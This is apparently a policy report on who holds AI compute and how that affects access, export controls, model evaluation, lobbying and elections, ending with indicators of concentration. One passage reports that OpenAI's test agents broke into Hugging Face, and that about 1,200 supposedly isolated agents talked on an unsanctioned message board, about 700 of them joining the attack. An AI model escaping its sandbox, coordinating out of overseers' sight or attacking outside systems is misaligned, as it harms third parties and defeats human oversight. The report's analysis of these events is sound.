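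Open-weight models protect customers against one kind of cut-off, since a developer cannot withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. The OECD also credits open-source development with lowering the cost of entering the market and putting pressure on established companies' prices. However, the Stanford University survey *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) points out that running such models at scale usually requires proprietary chips and cloud services.

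The number of chips an open model needs depends mainly on its size and the number of users. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 chips and would run more comfortably on 16, or two standard servers. Renting 16 H100s at $2.74 an hour each costs about $384,000 a year. Buying them would cost $400,000 at Epoch AI's assumed price, plus the servers and running costs. Many governments could afford that. But two servers can answer only a limited number of people at once, so a national service would need many more.

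### Higher prices and longer queues

Rents can rise faster than a public budget. The cloud company Nebius raised its prices twice in 2026. The first increase, in May, averaged 29% for on-demand capacity and 51% for pre-emptible capacity, which is cheaper because Nebius can reclaim it when it needs the chips. Zhao (2026), in *GPU cloud services set off a wave of price rises*, reports that the second increase, from 1 October, took an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour and a newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50. These prices come from screenshots posted on X, but Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, gives the same range of increases, 17 to 21%.

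Before May, a B300 had cost about $6.10 an hour, so its price rose by 56% in around five months. A research group with $1 million could have rented almost 19 B300s for a year at the old price, but only 12 at the new one.

The shortage may since have eased. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows mixed price changes in the week to 28 November. The price of a B300 fell to $10.85 an hour, while prices rose for the older B200 (to $9.52), the H100 and the H200. A university that budgets from advertised prices may also overestimate its costs, because in October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53, 29% above the index of actual deals.

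A customer who can pay may still find that larger customers have already reserved the chips. Nebius's managers reportedly said that customers had booked capacity for the first half of 2028, in some cases tens of thousands of GPUs. Nebius also tested an auction of its scarce Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300), and the winners paid 15 to 20% more than its highest previous price. Zhao takes these details from an investor's posts, so they are less certain than the price increases, but they are consistent with Microsoft's shortage of compute for its cloud customers in 2026. A small customer is probably more likely to find no chips available when it needs more than to lose the ones it already rents.

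### Orders, contracts and missiles

Export restrictions can block rented access as well as purchases. US controls on Nvidia chips seriously delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Renting has been one way around such controls. The Chinese developer Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, held talks about renting more than 8,000 Blackwell GPUs from European cloud companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Moonshot's Bid to Rent 8,000+ Nvidia Blackwell GPUs via Europe* (2026), which cites a CNBC story. The White House wants to close this route. If it did so after Moonshot signed a lease, the company could lose access to the chips in the middle of a project.

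A government can also order a supplier to stop serving foreigners, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. That order applied to models, not rented chips, but cloud companies evidently think they could receive a similar one. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an implicit admission that the services remain exposed to US law. The promise would do little to help a hospital if the service went down during the legal challenge.

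Contract terms have also moved in favour of suppliers. According to a data-centre executive quoted by Zhao, a large cloud company might once have insisted on cancelling six months' rent if a single rack of servers failed. Data-centre operators have begun to soften such clauses. One contract made a customer who rented a small part of a building temporarily liable for the rent on all of it if the customer missed a payment. A university would never sign these wholesale contracts, but a cloud company with weaker guarantees from its landlord can promise less to its own customers.

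Suppliers can also change their plans before there is anything to rent. OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, a data-centre project important to Britain's hopes for domestic AI compute, and it has backed away from large projects in Norway and the United States.

Owning the compute would have prevented only some of these problems. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. A tenant with a copy of its data in another region could have moved its work there, an option the owner of a single data centre would not have had.

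### What "sovereign" products hand over

Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed the main products that five American companies sell as a way to reduce these risks:

| Company | What it sells | What the customer gains | What still ties the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | "AI factories", ready-made data centres often run by a national telecoms company | Local hosting, a local operator and open models to adapt | Nvidia's chips and software, since a move to AMD or Intel would mean rewriting code |
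| Microsoft | Public cloud with extra controls, clouds run by local partners, and disconnected systems | Its own encryption keys or, with a partner, a domestic operator | Microsoft's technology and, in the public cloud, exposure to US law |
| Google | A similar range, including a French cloud run by S3NS | A domestic operator under French law | Google's technology |
| Amazon | A European cloud separate from its global network, and disconnected systems for governments | Staff who live in the EU and data that stays there | Amazon's ownership through German subsidiaries |
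| OpenAI | Local versions of ChatGPT, local data storage and, in some countries, data centres | Better service in the national language and control over where data is stored | Models that the customer cannot inspect or alter |

Some of these controls keep data secret but don't protect the customer's access. A customer that keeps its encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud can make its data unreadable to Microsoft, but it will still lose the service if Microsoft switches it off.

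A cloud run by a local partner offers more protection, because a foreign government has less legal power over the operator. The French defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and French telecoms and IT companies set up Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Meinhardt and colleagues think this arrangement protects better against American data requests than Amazon's European cloud, which Amazon still owns. But S3NS and Bleu couldn't easily replace the American technology they are built on.

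Only the disconnected systems are designed to keep working after a cut-off. They run on the customer's premises or in a secure facility, and cleared local staff manage them. Most serve defence and intelligence agencies. Meinhardt and colleagues mention doubts about whether all of these systems are as isolated as their sellers claim. A customer who disconnects from the provider's network also can't use the provider's spare chips when it needs extra capacity.

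*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* compares these arrangements with the oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. The paper admits that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to take a resource, while AI companies present themselves as bringing one. But AI companies may also take something, since a country that lacks capital may offer OpenAI good national data in return for access. Meinhardt and colleagues say Iceland did this in a partnership to preserve its language. The exchange may be sensible for Iceland, which has little compute and got access to AI because it had something the company wanted, though it got a service rather than chips of its own.

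Governments can also spread the risk among suppliers. Malaysia hosts data centres from both Amazon and Alibaba, so it has an alternative if Washington or Beijing tries to cut it off. Tech Policy Press points out that this also exposes Malaysian data to both US and Chinese law. The EU plans to keep foreign providers out of sensitive work but leave them most other work, because no European cloud company could replace the American ones at scale.

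### A coalition, a pool or a national site

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to jointly host much more of the world's AI compute. Their "compute coalition" would be an informal network led by the United States, and members would not have to agree on every AI policy. They might speed up reviews of each other's investments, invest jointly in scarce minerals, and recognise each other's safety tests. The United States might also give members better access to chips.

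The proposal rests largely on the financial model of a 100 MW data centre, which compares ten countries. In the United States such a site would be worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. This is the estimated value of its future cash flow, not the cost of building it. A delay of one year would reduce the value by about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity would reduce it by $441 million. The model therefore favours countries that can get chips running quickly:

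| Country | Months from project approval to first operation | Months to full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 34 |
| United States | 24 | 36 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 46 |
| South Korea | 40 | 52 |
| Germany | 42 | 54 |

The last column adds the one year that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume every site needs to reach full capacity. They have only low to moderate confidence in the times outside the United States, and their estimate for the Emirates does not account for the war with Iran. A long war could move the Emirates from first place to sixth. Even if the German figure is a year too high, a German customer who needs chips soon will have to rent them while a data centre is planned and built.

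The main objection to the coalition is that its leader could also cut its members off. The June order to Anthropic made no exception for allies, and an ally in a loose network would have no treaty to invoke against another such order. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allied worries about American reliability "understandable" but consider American technology and capital indispensable. Their model also measures only what a site is worth to its owner, so a country could rank well even if all its chips served customers abroad.

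Middle powers could instead pool their compute without the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues object that such groups would be too small to compete with China or lead to unequal partnerships with authoritarian states. Size matters for training frontier models, but much less for keeping public services running or sharing a research supercomputer, as European countries already do through EuroHPC.

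A more practical difficulty is that shared projects move slowly when many governments have to agree. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, and that month the first Nvidia chips arrived at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. A year after the expressions of interest, construction had not begun on any gigafactory.

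A country that builds alone can set its own schedule and decide who gets the chips. It also carries all the financial risk, and it still has to import the chips, as Kazakhstan found. A 100 MW data centre would be large but still too small for frontier training. Building alone makes more sense for a small emergency reserve.

### Which work can run on rented machines

Rented compute is good enough for most everyday use of existing models. A tax office that loses its supplier can switch to another if it has already tested a second model and kept its data in a form that both can read. This preparation costs money, and many offices will be tempted to skip it. Those that do will benefit little from the large number of competing developers on the day their service stops.

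Ordinary research can also tolerate interruptions. A training program can save the model's weights every few hours, so a laboratory that loses its chips can resume on other machines. This makes pre-emptible capacity attractive for experiments without a deadline. Price rises are harder to cope with, because a grant is usually fixed in advance. A team with a three-year project should try to reserve its chips for the whole period, even if the hourly price might later fall.

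Defence and emergency services shouldn't depend on rented access alone. They need compute most in a crisis, when a foreign provider may have other priorities or orders from its own government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that access might slow down or stop during one. A government needs machines on its own territory, a downloaded model, spare parts, and staff who have practised running the system without outside help for this work. It can still rent extra capacity outside a crisis.

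Frontier training is the least clear case, because OpenAI and Anthropic do it on rented chips. But they sign contracts worth billions of dollars, and both they and the main companies they rent from are American. A foreign developer would need thousands of connected chips for months and would have to compete for them with customers who are already booking for 2028. A new export rule could also end its lease before the model was finished. Starting a frontier training run on rented American chips would be risky for a foreign developer unless it had both a long contract and the US government's consent.

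## Who can act on AI policy when few hold the compute

A foreign developer needs the US government's consent to train on American chips, although that government owns few of them, because American law reaches the companies that do. Acting on AI policy covers at least five powers, and most of them depend on something other than compute:

| Power | Main holders in late 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
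| Making binding rules | Legislatures, government agencies and courts | Legal authority over the company, but no compute |
| Inspecting and testing models | Developers, a few government institutes and outside evaluators | Access to the model, and often only a little compute |
| Restricting the supply of chips | Above all, the US government | Legal power over chip designers and factories, but no compute |
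| Slowing or stopping development | Developers, governments, and local voters who can block data centres | Control of a training project or of something it needs |
| Shaping opinion and elections | Companies, wealthy donors, campaign groups and the press | Money or public trust |

### Lawmakers, agencies and courts

A parliament can regulate AI companies without owning GPUs if it has legal authority over them or governs a market they don't want to lose. Because most frontier developers are American, the US Congress could do more than any other legislature to bind them, but its members haven't agreed on how. Hashim and Irwin (2026) describe many competing proposals in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, even said he supported a "kill switch" for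 models that go rogue.

In November Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would set a minimum federal standard and treat AI that trains its own more powerful successors as a separate kind of catastrophic risk. That same week California released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI laboratories (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and Hashim thinks this makes strong legislation much more likely (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). But Irwin, Hashim and Ford point out that the winners agree on little, and President Trump could veto whatever they pass (2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*).

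The executive branch can act faster than Congress. In June 2026, its order cut off every customer's access to two Anthropic models within hours. Its longer dispute with Anthropic began when the company asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

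Anthropic has had mixed results in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic had the use of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but this did not protect it, and only the courts have limited what the government could do.

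A US state can also sue a large developer without having any compute of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while the company was testing their hacking skills. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The court has not yet decided the case, and a judgment could take years.

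Much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from METR, an independent evaluator. In August it reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR didn't need many chips to find this out, but an investigation like this depends on records that the developer holds.

### Testing a model takes access more than chips

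Anyone who evaluates a model needs compute to run it and permission to use it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) analyses how these needs affect evaluators' independence. It defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They must also be able to repeat the tests and continue their work.

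Adan and colleagues then ask two questions about each evaluation. Who decides what to test and how to score it (design authority)? And who controls the compute, data, funding and model access (infrastructure authority)? The answers give four combinations:

| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator designs the test** | *Constrained independence*: the evaluator works freely until money runs out | *Dependent innovation*: the evaluator has a good test but needs someone's permission to run it |
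| **Others design the test** | *Execution without design*: the evaluator runs other people's tests | *Extractive collaboration*: the evaluator supplies data or labour |

Adan and colleagues applied this scheme to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. Only two reached high independence, and in each an African team held both kinds of authority. One was a study of speech recognition by Sunbird AI in Uganda, and the other was a collection of labelled tweets in Southern African languages. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on outside infrastructure reached partial independence at most. The link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

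Some of these projects needed little compute. Sunbird used about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $55 at October 2026 H100 rental prices. A Spanish team trained a model to read fetal ultrasound scans on one consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for that study, but the Spanish team did all the analysis. Adan and colleagues attribute this division of work to differences in expertise, institutional capacity and authority. A shortage of GPUs can't explain it, because the training needed only one consumer card.

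Model access is a separate problem that even a national supercomputer wouldn't solve, because nobody can run a closed model without its weights. The African research community Masakhane tested OpenAI and Anthropic models with Uhura, a test it designed, partly with free credits from OpenAI. The researchers could send questions and read the answers, but they could not look inside the models, and the companies could have ended their access at any time. None of the benchmarking projects had documented access to a model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the decision to release it. The weights of open models are free, but the largest of these models need a dozen or more H100s to run.

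The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, shows how much an inspector can do without frontier-scale compute. Even Isambard-AI, Britain's big academic machine, has only 0.3% of OpenAI's compute. In December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Many universities could afford that, but few could get access to a frontier model with its safeguards off, as the institute did. The institute also tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. An inspector that needs a developer's consent for such access can lose it, no matter how many chips it owns.

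Britain also had a leading part in three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members did:

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises it led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
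| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea and the EU AI Office (each) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Canada is rich and has some of the world's best-known AI researchers, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Canada may have preferred to focus on translation and analysis, but the published reports don't show whether this was the reason.

Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. It first annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and later wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. In most risk categories, the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyans were well placed to notice scoring errors but had little control over the scorers. Kenya's seat in the network gave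 it more say over the questions, but there is no record that it brought any compute. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, and because many tests need little compute, supplying what it lacks might cost little. Adan and colleagues want every participant in such exercises to receive model access and compute directly and to lead at least one part.

Some inspections need a large cluster. To learn how training gave a model a dangerous ability, a laboratory may have to repeat part of that training, and only cluster owners and their biggest tenants can do this at full scale.

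### Licences for chips, and for renting them out

The United States can restrict AI chips worldwide because so few companies make them. American firms design most advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes the large majority using American technology. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with that technology. Chip factories must also presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise or its designer has US approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, can therefore control most of the world's supply by supervising a handful of designers and factories. Sastry and colleagues were referring to this kind of leverage when they called the supply chain concentrated.

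Chips are harder to control once they have left the factory. A company in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips legally and rent them to a Chinese developer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that they need a licence to supply a company with headquarters in China wherever it operates, but the guidance did not cover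 Chinese companies that rent chips.

The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, has two main parts. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion to China. They also need one for any destination if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

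Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million points of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so scores about 15,800:

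12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A cluster at the threshold would be slightly larger than one Canadian academic cluster and would draw about a megawatt. The 8,000 Blackwell chips that the Chinese developer Moonshot hoped to rent in Europe would be more than ten times the threshold, even if each counted as only one H100. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several linked sites, because the rule adds those sites together.

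The US government cannot easily repossess chips already in a foreign data centre, so it relies on the threat of withholding future ones. A data centre that already provides Chinese companies with enough compute to require a licence has until mid-February 2027 to obtain one, or it may "face future export restrictions". The threat works because the operator will eventually need replacement chips.

It is too early to know how well any of this will work. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's legal claims about earlier data centres contestable. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts argue that such pressure could speed up China's shift to its own chips. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in discouraging controls, but the argument is plausible because American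 controls lose their force over any developer that can manage without American technology.

### A six-week pause

A developer can slow its own work more easily than outsiders can slow it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

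The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the delay. One likely reason is that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and may recover some of the lost time when the large run begins. Its competitors are also continuing their work. A developer with a huge amount of compute can therefore decide when its own next model appears, but has little control over when dangerous capabilities arrive.

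A joint slowdown would do more, but it would need an agreement between competitors or a law. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump replied that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". These companies own or rent a large part of the world's AI compute, yet they could not get the president to accept a rule they had asked for. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to the others, so it can sincerely want a law and still not act without one. The request may still have been partly for show, since each company could have slowed down alone, as Anthropic later did.

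Local voters can slow data centre construction without technical expertise. On the day of the midterm elections, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors the next morning to expect short-term bans that might affect about 45% of planned growth in US capacity. Technology shares fell that week. However, a ban on new data centres is a crude way to govern AI, because it affects careful and careless developers alike, leaves existing chips running, and will lead some projects to move to another state or abroad.

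### What lobbying totals leave out

AI companies' spending on federal lobbying grew quickly in 2026. The Norwegian technology site Digi.no summarises Financial Times figures for the first half of the year in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The table sets them beside the compute each company owned at the end of 2025:

| Company | Compute owned (H100-equivalents) | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 |
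|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | About 3.2 million | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | Very little | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | Almost none | $2.22 million |

These companies' lobbying spending doesn't track who holds compute. Anthropic owned hardly any chips but spent more than half as much on lobbying as Google. OpenAI used more compute than Anthropic but spent less. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also outspent Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry's chips, in the second quarter.

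Lobbying totals are an even worse guide to which companies get the policies they want. Companies often spend more when they are in trouble. Anthropic's spending nearly tripled during its dispute with the Pentagon, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a further industry-wide rise in the third quarter to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of regulation. The totals also include lobbying on subjects other than AI. Meta, which also has social networks to defend, spent $5.9 million that quarter, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

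Some of the most valuable access doesn't appear in lobbying reports. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held bilateral meetings with heads of government, much as a visiting president would (Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*). Money doesn't seem to be what limits lobbying, either. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $5.7 million an hour, and its lobbying for half a year cost less than 25 minutes of that spending.

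### The midterm elections

The effect of campaign money is easier to judge than that of lobbying because elections have winners. According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, so Leading the Future does not represent everyone who holds compute.

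The Leading the Future network did badly. The most it spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million, to support the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The network started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it received no new donations in the third quarter. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

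Leading the Future seemed to do better in June, when Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in the state. The network had spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's loss was not a defeat for AI safety policy.

A super PAC can make its record look better by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that claimed a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56%. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so its overall win rate would mean little.

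The losses don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, since Republicans lost almost everywhere that night, including most of those whom Public First backed in close races. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. The safest conclusion is that tens of millions of dollars could not save the industry's candidates in a bad year for their party. A developer could also use its compute to try to influence opinion through its chatbot's answers, but campaign figures wouldn't show this.

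### Do owners control policy?

Connerly (2026) reports in *Compute as Power* that an event at Duke University in February 2026 opened with the claim that "whoever controls compute has leverage over everyone else". The claim holds fairly well between compute owners and their customers, but the record of 2026 is more mixed between owners and governments.

The best evidence of corporate influence comes from chip exports. Nvidia strongly opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration dropped it. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been key drivers of the argument for selling chips to China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026) describes in *The Ring of Global Compute* how Huang spent years cultivating officials in Washington, Taipei and Beijing. But other companies and some US allies had also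 protested against the rule. Nvidia's influence came from designing and selling chips, and it isn't one of the large owners of compute.

This influence weakened suddenly. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with an employee of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. The government published its stricter export rule four days later. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council wrote the rule, although export controls are normally the Commerce Department's job.

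Even the stricter rule benefits the largest owners. American companies that run data centres in the five named countries don't need the new licences, so Amazon can bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The US government may have exempted these companies because it trusted them more or because it wanted to help them.

It is also much easier to block a law than to pass one. Leading the Future lost the competitive general election on which it spent the most, but the United States still had no comprehensive AI law of the kind it opposes. New rules need the agreement of both Congress and the president, so a company that likes the present rules needs only a divided Congress or a friendly president. This may be why the industry's opponents of regulation have lost elections without suffering many policy defeats so far, and why the company leaders who asked for legislation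 in September did not get it.

Owners of AI compute and chip designers can delay rules, obtain exceptions and make their case to presidents. But they don't control policy, because the government can suspend their models, exclude them from contracts and block sales to their customers.

### Few targets for whom?

In some cases, concentration instead helps regulators because they have few companies to supervise. California knew whom to sue, and in June the Commerce Department had to contact only one company to remove two frontier models from the market. A small British institute can keep up with frontier models because only a few developers make them.

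The advantage shrinks as a regulator tries to cover more. Five developers used between a third and a half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. A regulator that watched only those five would see most frontier training but miss at least half of the compute. The November rule applies to data centres with as few as 760 H100s, so officials will have to find out who rents chips at many small sites abroad. They will depend heavily on sellers and operators to report honestly.

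A regulator also has to want to act, and agencies can disagree even when the target is obvious. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had favoured putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so.

Most governments have no legal power over the few companies that hold the compute. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a state hosting compute may be able to regulate the AI work done on it, and Brazil can inspect a data centre in São Paulo. But since November, a non-American owner of that data centre has needed an American licence to buy advanced chips. Brazilian officials can send BIS comments on this requirement until 19 January.

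## Indicators that would track concentration and conversion

A data centre in São Paulo raises Brazil's score in any index that counts facilities by location, even if an American company owns it and sells all its GPU time abroad. Most published indices have this problem or a similar one. They can't show whether a country's own users get any of the compute, or whether they got it because of a policy seat or a strong research record. Much of the data for better indicators already exists, though some of the most useful figures are in contracts that few outsiders can read.

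### What the existing indices count

The longest series comes from the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) uses it to estimate the computing capacity of 56 countries over more than 30 years. The top 5% of countries held 58% of the listed capacity in 1993 and 65% in 2023, so concentration rose even as more countries joined the list. But China no longer declares many of its machines, and the World Bank considers its 2% share of listed capacity in June 2025 a likely underestimate. Most large commercial clusters are missing too, so a change in the Top500 may only reflect a change in who takes part.

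Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks 36 countries using 42 indicators, which are listed in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024). Only four concern infrastructure: exports of semiconductor parts, the number of Top500 supercomputers, their combined speed, and internet speed. None of the four counts AI chips. The policy score depends on whether a country has an AI strategy, how many AI laws it has passed and how often its legislators mention AI, so more mentions alone could raise a country's score.

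The tool puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

A country can lose points in the Global AI Vibrancy Tool because the leader has pulled further ahead. The tool replaces missing figures with the median of all countries, so a country below the median scores higher by not reporting. Four senior staff members chose the default weights, though users can change them. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and streamlined the list of indicators. Another update is due by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

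The OECD based its AI index, published in 2026, on its five policy recommendations to governments, including international co-operation. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran 2026) reproduces the scores for 2024. France scores 0.61 for infrastructure and the United States 0.72, although the whole EU has less than 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States hosts most of it. The infrastructure score must therefore cover much besides AI chips. For international co-operation, France scores 0.60 and the United States 0.59, the median of the 38 countries. This component probably doesn't measure influence over compute, since two countries with such different positions score almost the same.

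Tran also explains why scores for resources cannot show how well a country uses them. In Tran's model, an institution's capability changes according to a simple balance:

change in capability = (fraction converted × incoming opportunities) − losses

An index of resources gives some idea of the opportunities coming into a country, but it doesn't measure what fraction of them the country converts or how much it loses. Two countries with the same score could therefore be moving in opposite directions.

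The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) covers 67 countries and comes closer to measuring compute. But its indicator for data-centre investment counts announced capacity, such as the 5,796 MW due to be built in the United States over three years. The 2024 edition also dropped seven indicators and added four, including clean energy and energy independence, so a country's rank could change because the method had changed. Energy belongs in a guide for governments that want to build data centres, but researchers can't use an index that includes it to test whether electricity or diplomacy brought a country its compute.

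Some of the indices in Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) deal mainly with human rights or public services, so their rankings shouldn't be read as rankings of compute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists documented facilities and commitments instead of giving national totals, and it separates three forms of compute because each gives a different kind of access. This approach is sensible while the data are so poor, but such a list can't show a trend. OECD's *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* advised governments to plan for capacity, effectiveness and resilience, but most published figures still cover only capacity.

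### Seven indicators

The seven indicators below track compute from ownership to use. They shouldn't be averaged into one score, because a country that gained data centres but lost control over them might then appear unchanged.

| Indicator | Formula | Main data source | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Sum of the five largest shares; HHI = sum of all squared percentage shares; both by owner and by user | Epoch AI's estimates | Quarterly for owners, yearly for users |
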